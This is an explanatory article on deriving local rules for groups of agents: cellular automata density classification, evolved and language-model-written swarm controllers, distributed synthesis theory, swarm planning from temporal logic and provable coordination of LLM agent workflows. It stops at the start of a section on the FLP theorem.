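Compilers exist for patterns on a line, brick structures and DNA tiles because somebody worked out a theory for each kind of goal. Most goals have no such theory, so engineers test candidate rules and keep whichever score best. The candidates can come from a person, an evolutionary algorithm or a language model. Researchers have studied this approach closely on a small voting problem that no single rule of the permitted kind can solve perfectly.

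### A majority vote without a count

In the *density classification* task, cells form a ring, and each is in state 0 or 1. At every step, all cells update together using the same look-up table, which takes in the r cells on either side. Every cell must end up in whichever state was more common at the start. The number of cells is odd, so there are no ties. Redeker (2014), in *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules*, writes that it is unclear who first posed the task, but that it became popular after Packard used it to test rules found by artificial evolution.

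A computer with access to the whole ring would count, but the cells have no counter, no cell is special, and each cell's single bit is both part of the input and the cell's only memory. The theory of self-repairing lines doesn't help because the correct result depends on a starting configuration that the cells overwrite as they work.

The obvious rule is for each cell to adopt the majority state in its neighborhood. *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das, 1996) reports that, with r = 3, this rule failed on all 10,000 random starts tested on a ring of 149 cells. Blocks of 1s and 0s form quickly. Where two blocks meet, the cells on each side already match their local majority, so the boundary never moves.

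### Why no single rule works on every ring

Land and Belew had trouble improving the rules they evolved for density classification, which led them "to wonder whether such a CA [cellular automaton] actually exists" (quoted by Redeker). In 1995 they proved that no two-state rule correctly classifies every starting configuration on rings of every size. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, 2011) gives another proof, which shows that a perfect rule could never change the number of 1s.

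Suppose a perfect rule turns some ring of 11 cells with six 1s into a ring with seven. Build a larger ring from 100 copies of the original 11 cells, followed by 101 cells in state 0. It has 600 1s among 1,201 cells, a narrow minority, so every cell should end up in state 0. But after one step, each copy has gained a 1, and the ring has about 700 1s, a majority. The rule may act differently at the two ends of the row of copies, but with enough copies this doesn't matter. Cells don't remember the previous step, so the rule eventually turns every cell to 1, which is the wrong result for the ring it started with.

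Similar rings rule out every other change in the number of 1s. A perfect rule must therefore keep that number constant, which is impossible because a ring with six 1s and five 0s has to end up with eleven 1s.

Rules that make random choices have the same problem. If such a rule has any chance of changing the number of 1s, Bušić and colleagues can build a ring on which there is some chance that the number crosses the halfway mark and the ring ends in the wrong state.

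The theorem requires one rule to work on rings of every size. On a ring of 149 cells, a table with r = 74 could solve the task in one step because every cell would see the whole ring. Redeker also points out that the proof doesn't exclude a perfect rule whose cells pass through extra states on the way to 0 or 1. *A sequential solution to the density classification task using an intermediate alphabet* (2024) uses extra symbols.

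The same paper notes that a very similar task, *parity*, does have a perfect two-state rule. Every cell must end up in state 1 if the ring starts with an odd number of 1s, and in state 0 otherwise. A table with r = 4 achieves this on rings with an odd number of cells. A reader could not tell from the wording of the two goals that one is possible and the other is not.

### What evolution found

Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin published a much better rule than local majority in 1978, originally for another problem. A cell in state 0 takes the majority among itself and two cells to its left, and a cell in state 1 takes the majority among itself and two cells to its right. Capcarrère and Sipper (2001) report in *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata* that this rule correctly classifies about 81.5% of random starts on 149 cells.

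Redeker says the same rule correctly classifies 97% "of the densities" on a ring of that size. The gap probably comes from how the starting states were chosen. When each cell is set by a coin toss, the number of 1s is between 69 and 80 about two-thirds of the time, and such nearly even splits are the hardest to classify. A test that gives every density equal weight includes many uneven splits, which are easy.

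Mitchell and colleagues searched for rules with a *genetic algorithm*, which imitates natural selection. With r = 3, a rule is a list of 128 output bits, one for each possible view, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> rules. Each run began with 100 random rules and scored every rule on 100 starts. The best 20 survived, and the others were replaced by 80 offspring, each of which combined parts of two survivors and had two random changes. Each run lasted 100 generations, so the 300 runs together examined at most about 2.4 million rules.

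The researchers spread the training starts evenly over all densities because the search made little progress on coin-toss starts. Most runs then found a shortcut. One such rule turns every cell to 0 unless there is a block of at least seven 1s, in which case it expands that block. Long blocks are more common when there are many 1s, so the rule got about 90% of its training starts right. On 10,000 coin-toss starts it did much worse, and on larger rings it was hardly better than guessing:

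| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority (designed by hand) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expand long blocks (evolved) | 65.2% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| Compare blocks (evolved) | 76.9% | 72.5% | 71.4% |

Several runs found the more sophisticated kind of rule in the last row. Its cells first form blocks, as under local majority. A boundary with 1s on its left and 0s on its right stays still, but at the opposite kind of boundary, a region of alternating 0s and 1s appears and spreads in both directions. This region reaches the far end of the shorter block first and cuts it off, so the longer block takes over. In this way the cells compare two lengths without counting. Mitchell and colleagues discovered this by watching the rule run, because they could learn almost nothing about the strategy from its 128 bits.

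Later searches improved the scores. Genetic programming, which evolves small programs instead of lists of bits, reached 82.3% in 1996. Another search reached 86.0% by evolving the test starts along with the rules, so that the tests got harder as the rules got better. *Very effective evolutionary techniques for searching cellular automata rule spaces* (Wolz and de Oliveira, 2008) reported a few thousand rules that beat the previous best.

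*Neural cellular automata* replace random changes with calculated ones. A small neural network, with the same weights in every cell, replaces the look-up table, and cells can hold numbers between 0 and 1. A computer runs the cells for some steps, measures how far the result is from the goal, and calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, and repeats. This is *gradient descent*, the usual way to train a neural network, and it requires a score that changes smoothly with the weights. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) describes how the cells in an image of a digit can jointly classify the digit by changing its color. *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses density classification to study how differences in the way cells communicate affect the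 consensus they reach.

### Two rules that succeed together

After the impossibility proof, researchers looked for small changes to the task that would make it solvable. Fukś, in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, allowed the cells to switch rules partway through. They start with the *traffic rule*, under which each 1 is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Then they switch to local majority with r = 1. Here is a ring of nine cells that starts with five 1s:

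| Step | Rule just applied | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 111001100 |
| 1 | Traffic | 110101010 |
| 2 | Traffic | 101010101 |
| 3 | Traffic | 010101011 |
| 4 | Majority | 101010111 |
| 5 | Majority | 110101111 |
| 6 | Majority | 111011111 |
| 7 | Majority | 111111111 |

The traffic rule never changes the number of cars, so the majority state stays the same. It also spreads the cars out. Eventually, no two cars are adjacent if there are fewer cars than empty places, and no two empty places are adjacent if there are more. Fukś proved that (n − 2)/2 steps, rounded down, are enough for this on a ring of n cells. Only the majority state can then form blocks of two or more cells, and the majority rule expands these blocks until they fill the ring.

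This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the cells no longer follow one fixed rule. They need a clock and the value of n to switch rules at the right step. Capcarrère, Sipper and Tomassini changed the required output instead. They used only the traffic rule and let an observer read the answer from whichever state still forms blocks. This works on every ring, but the cells don't settle on a common state.

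The traffic and majority rules give the same output for six of the eight possible views. *Stochastic Cellular Automata Solve the Density Classification Problem with an Arbitrary Precision* (Fatès, 2011) combines them into a single random rule that needs no clock. In the other two views, a cell follows the majority rule with a small probability and the traffic rule otherwise. Most steps spread the two states out without changing the vote, and occasional majority steps slowly eliminate the losing state.

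With a lower probability of majority steps, the rule makes fewer errors but takes longer. An engineer can make the error rate as low as desired for any given ring size. But Fatès (2012), in *A note on the Density Classification Problem in Two Dimensions*, warns that the same probability may not be as accurate on other ring sizes. The engineer therefore needs to know roughly how large the ring is.

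A similar method did not work as easily on a two-dimensional grid as Fatès had expected. On a 21-by-21 grid, his version classified 70% of random starts correctly with a majority probability of 0.1. Lowering the probability to 0.01 raised this to 81% but made the process much slower. The obstacle seems to be the spreading step. *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016) reports that in two or more dimensions, no cellular automaton can space particles out as the traffic rule does on a ring.

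### From simulation to real robots

Robots have many more possible inputs than cells with a few neighbors, and trying thousands of bad controllers on real robots would be slow and damage them. Researchers therefore usually search in simulation. The *reality gap* is the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and its performance on real robots.

AutoMoDe, which Francesca and colleagues introduced in 2014, assembles controllers from parts that people wrote in advance. For the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, the parts are six behaviors, such as exploring, stopping and moving toward light, and six conditions, such as being on a black patch of floor or having several neighbors. The search chooses up to four behaviors, the conditions for switching between them and the numerical settings, and keeps the combinations that score best in simulation. The resulting controller is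 a diagram that a person can read.

The researchers compared AutoMoDe with a method that evolves a neural network to convert sensor readings directly into wheel speeds. On two tasks, gathering in one place and foraging, the neural networks did better in simulation, but AutoMoDe's controllers did better on the real robots.

Francesca and colleagues explain this through the trade-off between flexibility and overfitting in machine learning. A neural network can represent many behaviors, including ones that exploit details found only in the simulator, such as an unrealistically regular sensor error. Both these and useful behaviors raise the score, so the search can't separate them. The evolved rule that expanded long blocks of 1s was similarly overfitted to easy starts and one ring size. AutoMoDe can combine only parts that make sense on the real robot, so it has fewer ways to exploit simulator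 details. This restriction also means it can't find a controller that needs a behavior missing from its list.

Another way to reduce the gap is to change the simulator. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) used eight robots that can each detect only whether another robot is straight ahead. A controller sets a forward speed and a turning speed for each of the two cases, four numbers in all. The search favored controllers whose simulated behavior looked different from anything found before, with no particular task in mind, and it found ways to gather, disperse and circle.

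Mattson and colleagues measured the real robots first and made the simulated ones slightly less capable. For example, real robots that collided head-on couldn't reliably slide past each other, so the simulator shouldn't reward behaviors that depend on sliding. Controllers developed in a simulator without these adjustments were much less likely to work on the real robots.

A behavior that transfers to another kind of robot may still run at a different speed. In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026) ran the same code on large wheeled robots, small tabletop robots and flying robots. In one behavior, the robots move away from the group's center and back. All three groups did this, but a cycle took 7.6 seconds on the large robots, 12.0 on the tabletop robots and 26.9 on the flying ones. The code counted control steps, not seconds, and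 the large robots' controller ran at 21 steps per second while the flying robots' ran at 5.9. If the specification had included a time limit, the same program could have met it on one kind of robot and missed it on another.

### Controllers written by language models

Evolutionary methods need a formula that scores each attempt, and writing a good one can be difficult. A language model can instead start from a request in ordinary language. *GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns such a request into Python code for a group of wheeled robots. One request was for the robots to surround a moving target, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1.

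Several language-model agents work on the request in turn. One extracts constraints, such as avoiding collisions, and another lists the functions the program needs. Others write these functions, starting with those the rest depend on, and check them against the constraints. The code then runs in simulation, and a model that can interpret video checks whether the robots completed the task and suggests corrections. Finally, the system installs the code on the real robots. For the circling task, writing the code took about six minutes and installing it took two.

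Ji and colleagues tested GenSwarm in simulation on ten tasks, including flocking, exploring, forming shapes and pursuing a target. It succeeded in 81% of 1,000 trials, 100 per task. On six tasks with a different language model, it succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 40% and 31% for two general methods for generating code, even though the researchers ignored trials in which those methods produced code that wouldn't run. Without the video feedback, GenSwarm succeeded in 71% of trials, but with about 600 trials for each version, that difference could easily be due to chance. Both language models, o1-mini and GPT-4o, date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of what current models can do.

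Some parts of GenSwarm's programs are not local rules. In the circling task, a central station assigns each robot its place on the circle, so the identical robots don't have to divide up the places among themselves. The real robots also have no cameras. An indoor tracking system measures all their positions, and a server sends each robot only the information about its own surroundings.

*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) gives the language model less freedom. The system takes a spoken or written command, translates it into English if necessary, and rejects it if a safety filter classifies it as unsafe. A language model then arranges actions and conditions from a fixed list into a *behavior tree*, a branching plan of checks and actions. An ordinary program rejects the tree if its format is wrong or it contains anything that isn't on the list. As in AutoMoDe, the parts are fixed, but the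 language model builds the tree from a single command instead of searching through thousands of scored attempts.

Majeed and Majid compared eleven small open models, and trained one with 10 billion parameters on 2,063 artificial examples. On 50 new commands, training raised the share of trees that passed the format check from 0% to 72% with no example in the prompt, and from 94% to 98% with two. The check doesn't measure whether the swarm did what the user asked, so a tree that sends robots toward an obstacle instead of away from it could pass. The system runs in a simulator, and Majeed and Majid leave proofs of safe behavior to future work.

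*Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) lets users invent hand gestures and describe in words what each should make the robots do. A language model then writes the code. Users steered 50 simulated robots through a maze and split them into two groups to score two goals at once. The researchers also demonstrated the system on real robots. Control is centralized, and the researchers leave self-organizing swarms to future work.

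In all three systems, the language model finishes writing the code before the robots run it. An 81% success rate therefore describes the process that produces programs, not any one program. A user can test a program many times, discard it if it fails and keep it unchanged if it works. If a language model chose each robot's actions while the robots were moving, tests would be a weaker guide to later behavior, because the same situation might produce a different action next time.

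### What a test shows and what a proof shows

A test estimates how often a rule works under the test's conditions. If a rule classified 10,000 random starts correctly, we could be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.03% of starts chosen the same way. But a ring of 149 cells has about 7 × 10<sup>44</sup> possible starts, so the rule could still fail on 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> of them. We could also infer little from this result about larger rings, or about starts chosen deliberately to make the rule fail.

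A proof covers every starting state, as it does for the robots that build TERMES structures, but only under its assumptions. Fukś's pair of rules works perfectly when every cell follows them exactly, but *Quantum cellular automata for quantum error correction and density classification* (Guedes, Winter and Müller, 2023) describes the pair as very ineffective when random errors occur, partly because the traffic rule carries errors around the ring.

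Whether a rule works can also depend on the size of the system. Under *Toom's rule*, each cell on a grid takes the majority state among itself and its neighbors to the north and east. Bušić and colleagues proved that this rule classifies density on an infinite grid, where the minority state forms only finite islands that the rule erases. When Fatès tested it on a 9-by-9 grid whose edges wrap around, it classified only 53.6% of random starts correctly. It gave the wrong answer in 0.7% of cases and never settled on an answer in the rest. It can fail to settle because a horizontal line of 1s can go all the way around such a grid, and the rule leaves that line unchanged.

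A proof that a group will eventually succeed may also give no useful estimate of how long it will take. In *Optimization of Swarm Behavior Assisted by an Automatic Local Proof*, Coppola and de Croon (2018) began with a rule that provably leads simple robots to form a chosen pattern from any connected starting arrangement. The robots have no memory, can't communicate and see only the eight places around them. They choose at random among the actions the rule allows, and forming even simple patterns with a few robots took hundreds of moves.

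Coppola and de Croon then used evolution to make the rule form patterns faster while keeping the proof valid. The proof depends on conditions about what a single robot can see and do, so a computer can check every candidate rule, and the check takes no longer for a larger swarm. The search first removed actions that the proof didn't need, then adjusted how often robots choose each remaining action. In simulation, the improved rules formed patterns faster, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The second stage became difficult for larger patterns, because measuring speed, unlike checking the proof's conditions, requires simulating the whole swarm.

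## Compiling a written specification into programs for separate agents

Coppola and de Croon could keep their proof valid during the search because they had worked out its conditions in advance for one kind of task. A more ambitious approach is to write any requirement in a formal language and have a compiler generate programs that provably meet it. Such compilers exist for a single program, but no compiler can handle every requirement for two programs that receive different inputs. Practical methods therefore restrict which requirements the user can specify or what information the agents can lack.

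### Requirements about time

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for describing how a system should behave over time. Its most common version, linear temporal logic, adds operators such as *always*, *eventually*, *next* and *until* to the usual "and", "or" and "not". In this language, "every request is eventually answered" becomes:

always (request → eventually answer)

At every moment, if there is a request, there must be an answer at that moment or later.

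*Synthesis of Reactive Systems* (Finkbeiner, 2016) uses the example of an arbiter, a circuit that gives two clients access to a shared connection. The arbiter must never give both clients access at once, which is a safety property. It must also eventually answer every request from each client, which gives two liveness properties. A circuit that ignores all requests and gives each client access in turn satisfies this specification. A user who wants access granted only in response to requests has to add that requirement.

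Some specifications are impossible for any program to satisfy. Suppose the arbiter must give a grant exactly when a request will arrive at the next step. Every sequence of requests has a correct sequence of grants, but to produce it the arbiter would have to predict whether a request will arrive next. In 1957 Alonzo Church asked for a method that determines whether a suitable program exists and constructs one if it does.

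Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as a game. The environment chooses the inputs, the program chooses the outputs, and the program wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the specification. Their algorithm determines which side can always win. If the program can, the algorithm also produces a winning strategy that needs only finite memory.

For linear temporal logic, the worst-case time for synthesis grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the specification, roughly as 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>. Many useful specifications are easier than the worst case, and engineers have used synthesis to produce an arbiter for a standard on-chip bus.

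### Two processes that cannot see each other's inputs

*Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1990) extended Church's problem to several processes. The user provides a temporal specification and a diagram of which process can send information to which. A solution consists of one finite-state program for each process, and together the programs must satisfy the specification for every possible input.

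They proved that this problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer for every specification. It is undecidable even for two processes, A and B, if the environment sends each one an input that the other can't see.

The proof relies on the halting problem. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it eventually stops. Pnueli and Rosner showed how to turn any Turing machine into a specification that A and B can satisfy if and only if the machine stops. An algorithm that could determine, for every specification, whether A and B can satisfy it would therefore also solve the halting problem.

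*Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2005) gives a version of the proof in which the environment sends A and B separate start signals. After its signal, each process must write out the Turing machine's successive configurations, one symbol at a time. A temporal formula can't directly require each configuration to follow from the one before, because the tape can grow without limit and the formula can't compare symbols arbitrarily far apart. But it can compare two configurations that A and B write at the same time.

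The specification therefore requires each process to begin with C1 and C2. It also requires that if A's configuration is the successor of the one B is writing at the same time, A's next configuration must be the successor of B's next one. The same applies with A and B swapped. To keep the example simple, suppose each configuration takes one period to write, and B starts one period after A:

| Period | A writes | B writes |
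|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1 | Nothing |
| 2 | C2 | C1 |
| 3 | Must be C3 | C2 |

In period 2, A's configuration is the successor of B's, so this must also be true in period 3. B writes C2 in period 3, so A must write C3. A can't see when B started, so it has to write C3 third in every run, even when nothing would expose a mistake. By the same argument, B has to write C3 third. This forces both to write C4 fourth, and so on. *Global Winning Conditions in Synthesis of Distributed Systems with Causal Memory* (2021) summarizes the idea by saying that the environment can change the distance between the two simulations, and neither process has any information about it.

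A and B can therefore satisfy these requirements only by carrying out the machine's whole computation. The last requirement is that both eventually write a symbol meaning the machine has stopped, which they can do only if the machine does stop.

The theorem doesn't mean that every such specification is difficult. A computer can try all pairs of small programs, then larger ones, and check each pair against the specification. If a solution exists, this search will find it, but if there is none, the search never ends. No compiler can reliably recognize every specification that has no solution. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes *bounded synthesis*, which searches for programs of a fixed size and works for any communication layout. If it finds nothing with ten states per program, there may still be a solution with eleven.

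### Which communication layouts avoid the problem

Finkbeiner and Schewe showed that a layout has an algorithm that decides every specification if and only if it has no *information fork*. An information fork is a pair of processes in which each receives information from the environment that the other can't fully deduce.

| Layout | Information fork? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A and B have separate inputs | Yes | Neither knows the other's input |
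| B has its own input and also receives A's | No | B knows everything A knows |
| Pipeline, in which each process informs only the next | No | Each process can work out what later ones receive |
| Two-way ring of four, with one receiving outside input | No | The two neighbors of that process get the same broadcast, and the fourth hears only from them |
| Two-way ring of five, with one receiving outside input | Yes | The two farthest processes can receive different information from their other neighbors |

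If a layout has no fork, its processes can be ordered from best to worst informed. A better-informed process can simulate a less-informed one, so the algorithm can handle them one at a time, starting with the best informed. Checking a layout for forks is quick, but each additional level of information can add another exponential to the synthesis time.

Writing one of the programs by hand can remove a fork, because the compiler then has fewer programs to find. In the ring of five, it is enough to write the program for one of the two farthest processes by hand. Finkbeiner and Schewe suggest that this could help with maintenance, where engineers usually change only a few components at a time.

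Letting A and B read each other's outputs isn't enough to remove the fork. The specification can require them to encrypt their outputs with keys that the environment sends, so that each can read the other's symbols but not decrypt them. A can't use its output to report its input to B, because that would violate the specification.

The problem can become decidable if the specification does not constrain the messages the processes send each other. *Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* (2020) proves this for two processes where messages always arrive in one direction but may fail to arrive in the other. The algorithm still takes quadruply exponential time.

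Requiring every process to run the same program makes the problem harder. *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) proves that the problem can then be undecidable even in a layout with no information fork. This matters for robot swarms, whose robots usually run the same program.

*Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) concludes that, with fixed communication links, the problem is guaranteed to be solvable only if the layout is essentially a pipeline or the user accepts limits on the specifications.

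### Planning for two agents with partial views

A deadline makes the problem decidable because it leaves only finitely many plans, but the problem may still be very hard. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) studied two agents that share a goal and act for a fixed number of steps, the *horizon*. At each step, each agent makes an observation and chooses an action. The two actions together determine the reward and the probabilities of what happens next.

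An agent's *policy* gives its action for every sequence of observations it might have made. The question is whether some pair of policies has an expected total reward of at least K. This model is called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (DEC-POMDP).

Suppose each agent has two possible observations and two possible actions. Over five steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different histories, which allows 2<sup>31</sup> policies. Two agents therefore have 2<sup>62</sup> possible pairs of policies, or about 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Over ten steps, they have 2<sup>2046</sup> pairs.

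Planning for two agents is harder than planning for a single controller, even when the number of possible policies is the same. A single controller can work out the best action for each history separately. With two agents, the best action for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on observations the first agent hasn't seen. The two policies therefore have to fit together across all the histories that could occur.

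Bernstein and colleagues compared the difficulty of these problems when the horizon is shorter than the number of states:

| Who chooses the actions | What they can observe | Difficulty of finding out whether a good enough plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | Everything | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| One controller | Only part of the situation | PSPACE-complete: solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |
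| Two agents | Each sees part, and together they see everything | NEXP-complete |
| Two agents | Each sees part, and together they may still miss something | NEXP-complete |

NEXP is the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could always guess the right option. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. They are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas this is only widely believed for NP-complete problems. Most theorists also expect NEXP-complete problems to take more than exponential time in the worst case.

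The proof starts with the problem of covering a square board with tiles so that neighboring tiles obey given rules. The board's size is given in binary, so 20 digits are enough to specify a board with a side of a million squares, which has 10<sup>12</sup> squares in total. Deciding whether a valid tiling exists is NEXP-complete.

Bernstein and colleagues convert the puzzle into a planning problem for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and gives one to each agent, which must name the tile there. The agents lose reward if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that break the rules for neighboring squares. Neither knows which square the other received, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same valid tiling.

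The planning problem also has to be small, so its states can't record both squares in full. Instead, each agent has to repeat its square's location digit by digit after answering. The environment stores one randomly chosen digit of each location and penalizes a mistake in that digit. The agents don't know which digits are stored, so they have to repeat every digit correctly.

These are worst-case results, so a particular team may have a much easier problem. But Rabinovich and colleagues later showed that finding a nearly optimal plan is, in general, just as hard as finding an optimal one.

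### A central plan divided among robots

*Automated synthesis of decentralized controllers for robot swarms from high-level temporal logic specifications* (Moarref and Kress-Gazit, 2019) avoids information forks by assuming that the environment is known and never changes, so no robot receives outside information that another lacks. A compiler can make one plan for the whole swarm, then divide it among groups of robots.

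In their example, the workspace has five regions, A to E, and the user has five requirements:

- The whole swarm must repeatedly gather in A.
- Every robot must repeatedly visit E, but not necessarily at the same time as the others.
- At least one robot must repeatedly visit B.
- There must never be robots in B and E at the same time.
- No robot may enter D.

The compiler first finds a plan in which the whole swarm goes from A to B, E, C and back to A. On paper this satisfies every requirement, but a group of robots can't move from B to E instantaneously. Partway through the move, some robots would be in B and others in E. The compiler checks for such intermediate states, rules out the unsafe move and tries again. The next plan is safe, and the compiler divides it between two groups:

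| Step | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A |
| 1 | C | C |
| 2 | E | E |
| 3 | C | C |
| 4 | A | B |

After step 4, both groups return to step 0. They move at their own speeds, so the compiler also has to decide where they must wait for each other. They wait at step 0 so that the whole swarm gathers in A. If this were the only waiting point, group 2 could reach B while group 1 was still in E, so the compiler adds another at step 3.

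The central plan specifies only which regions contain robots, so the time needed to find it doesn't depend on the size of the swarm. A separate calculation finds the smallest number of robots that can carry out the plan and rejects plans that no finite swarm could follow. For example, if a plan requires robots to keep moving from region A to region B and they can't return to A, any finite number of robots in A will eventually run out.

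The method can miss solutions. To find the central plan, the compiler replaces "every robot must repeatedly visit E" with the stronger requirement that the whole swarm be in E at once. If the user also wants at least one robot in A at all times, the two requirements conflict and the compiler reports failure, although the robots could satisfy the original specification by taking turns visiting E.

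In a simulation with three groups of four robots, the compiler found the central plan in 11 milliseconds and the extra waiting points in 47. The time grew exponentially with the number of regions and could vary widely even for similar tasks. On a 4-by-4 grid with five randomly chosen safety requirements, it ranged from 1.7 to 78 seconds.

The guarantee covers movement between regions but not every detail of how the robots move. When Chen, Moarref and Kress-Gazit ran such plans on two kinds of real robot (*Verifiable Control of Robotic Swarm from High-level Specifications*, 2018), they had to add a control layer to prevent collisions and a way for robots that block each other's paths to find another route.

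*Distributed Control of Robotic Swarms from Reactive High-level Specifications* (Chen, Sun and Kress-Gazit) handles tasks that depend on outside events by giving every robot a copy of the central plan and assuming that all the robots can detect the events. In one example, the robots form triangles in three rooms when there is no danger and surround targets in two other rooms when there is. The robots use an auction among neighbors to decide which robot goes where. The researchers demonstrated this approach with ten robots. If only some robots could detect the danger, they would have to tell the rest before the swarm could follow the plan.

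### Projecting a workflow onto language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents can't use a plan fixed in advance, because nobody knows what the models will produce. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) deals with this by making agents announce their choices. The user writes one *global workflow*, which lists the actions and messages of all the agents. A compiler called ZipperGen then *projects* the workflow into a separate program for each agent.

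Most of the projection is simple. If the workflow contains a message from A to B, A's program gets an instruction to send it, B's gets an instruction to receive it, and the other programs get nothing. An action, such as a language model call, a tool call or a human decision, goes only into the program of the agent that performs it.

Branches and loops are harder because they affect several agents. In ZipperGen, exactly one agent owns each choice and makes it using only its own information. The compiler adds messages from the owner to all the other agents that take part in any branch.

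Bollig and colleagues show why such messages are necessary with a loop in which A tosses a coin and B performs one step each round, continuing as long as A's latest toss was heads. A sends B no messages, so B can't tell whether to perform two steps or twenty. B would have to do the same thing in both cases because it can't distinguish them, which is the argument Lynch found behind impossibility proofs.

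After projection, A announces its decision before every round. Suppose the loop starts with "heads" and A then tosses heads followed by tails:

| A's latest result | A's message to B | A's next toss | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (initial value) | Continue | Heads | Performs its first step |
| Heads | Continue | Tails | Performs its second step |
| Tails | Stop | None | Leaves the loop |

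Coordinating a loop this way requires extra communication. If ten agents take part in a loop of 100 rounds, the owner sends nine messages before each round and nine more to end the loop, or 909 in total.

### A planner, a reviewer and two other agents

In a longer example, a Planner makes a plan and decides whether a human Reviewer should look at it. In either case, an Executor carries out the plan, and an Orchestrator combines the result with any critique. The projection produces four programs:

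| Agent | Program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Make a plan and decide whether it needs review. Tell the Reviewer and the Orchestrator. If it does, send the plan to the Reviewer; otherwise, record that there was no review. Then send the plan to the Executor. |
| Reviewer | Wait for the Planner's decision. If there is a review, receive the plan, write a critique and send it to the Orchestrator. |
| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to the Orchestrator. |
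| Orchestrator | Wait for the Planner's decision. If there is a review, receive the critique. Then receive the result and write the summary. |

The Reviewer and the Executor can work at the same time, and the Executor may finish first. If the Orchestrator processed messages in order of arrival, it could take the result before the critique, and the run could then not finish as the workflow requires. Because of the Planner's announcement, the Orchestrator expects a critique and leaves the result in the queue until it has received the critique.

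The Executor gets no announcement because it does the same thing in both cases. It may therefore carry out a plan before the human has reviewed it. A user who wants approval first has to write a different workflow, in which the Reviewer chooses between "approve" and "reject" and the Executor acts only in the "approve" branch. The Executor's program then has to wait for the Reviewer's decision.

### What the theorem guarantees

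Bollig and colleagues proved two results about the projection and checked them in the proof assistant Lean 4. The first is that the separate programs match the workflow. Every run that the workflow allows is possible in the separate programs, with the announcements added, and removing the announcements from any complete run of the separate programs gives a run that the workflow allows. Each agent therefore sends and receives messages in the specified order, and an action that the workflow puts after a human's approval can't happen before it.

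The second result is that the programs are free from deadlock, which means that a run can be completed from any point it reaches.

Both results hold for every workflow whose data types match, so the compiler never has to report that such a workflow is impossible. This is consistent with Pnueli and Rosner's theorem because the language is more restricted than temporal logic. A choice can depend only on information that its owner has, and the owner tells everyone who takes part in its outcomes what was chosen, so the user can't require an agent to respond to something it has no way of knowing.

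The results also depend on the assumptions that messages between any two agents arrive in the order they were sent, that none are lost, and that the channels have unlimited capacity. Agents must also never crash, and every loop must eventually end. If the Reviewer never replies, the Orchestrator waits forever. This isn't a deadlock by the proof's definition, because the run could still finish if a reply came.

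Bollig and colleagues leave for future work the case where a model call never returns. Their software saves its progress and can continue after a restart, but their proof doesn't cover crash faults, the kind of failure assumed in the FLP theorem.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether any model's output is correct. In another example, two language models independently assess a patient's notes, then exchange their verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. If they still disagree, the workflow returns "unknown". The projection keeps the two models coordinated, but they may agree on the wrong diagnosis.

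A workflow also leaves less for the compiler to work out than a collective specification does, because the user has already decided which agent does what. ZipperGen can instead have a language model make that decision by writing a workflow while the system is running. ZipperGen then checks, projects and runs the workflow, with the same guarantee against deadlock.

In a small test, six models had to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run to write a valid workflow. Three of the models never succeeded. The other three produced 28 valid workflows, all of which ran to completion, but only 22 gave the right answer. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on its first attempt in all ten runs, yet four of the answers were wrong. (The models are old enough that these rates are weak evidence about current ones.)

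All six wrong answers had the same cause. The instructions were to return 0 for the whole expression if it contained a division by zero. The faulty workflows replaced only the division with 0 and added the rest of the expression, so they returned −10.

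## The FLP theorem: agreement when one member may stop

ZipperGen's guarantee against deadlock assumes that no agent crashes. Without that assumption, a group may be unable to guarantee even a single yes-or-no decision. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that in an asynchronous system, no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if one process may crash, even when every message arrives. Computer scientists call the theorem FLP, after the authors' initials.

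The question came partly from databases, as Lynch (2025) recalls in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*. When several computers take part in one transaction, they must either all record it or all discard it. Engineers were designing protocols for this and arguing informally that the protocols worked. In the summer of 1982, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson looked for both an algorithm and a proof that none existed. Some leading researchers had to review the proof several times because they couldn't quite believe it.

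### What the processes must achieve

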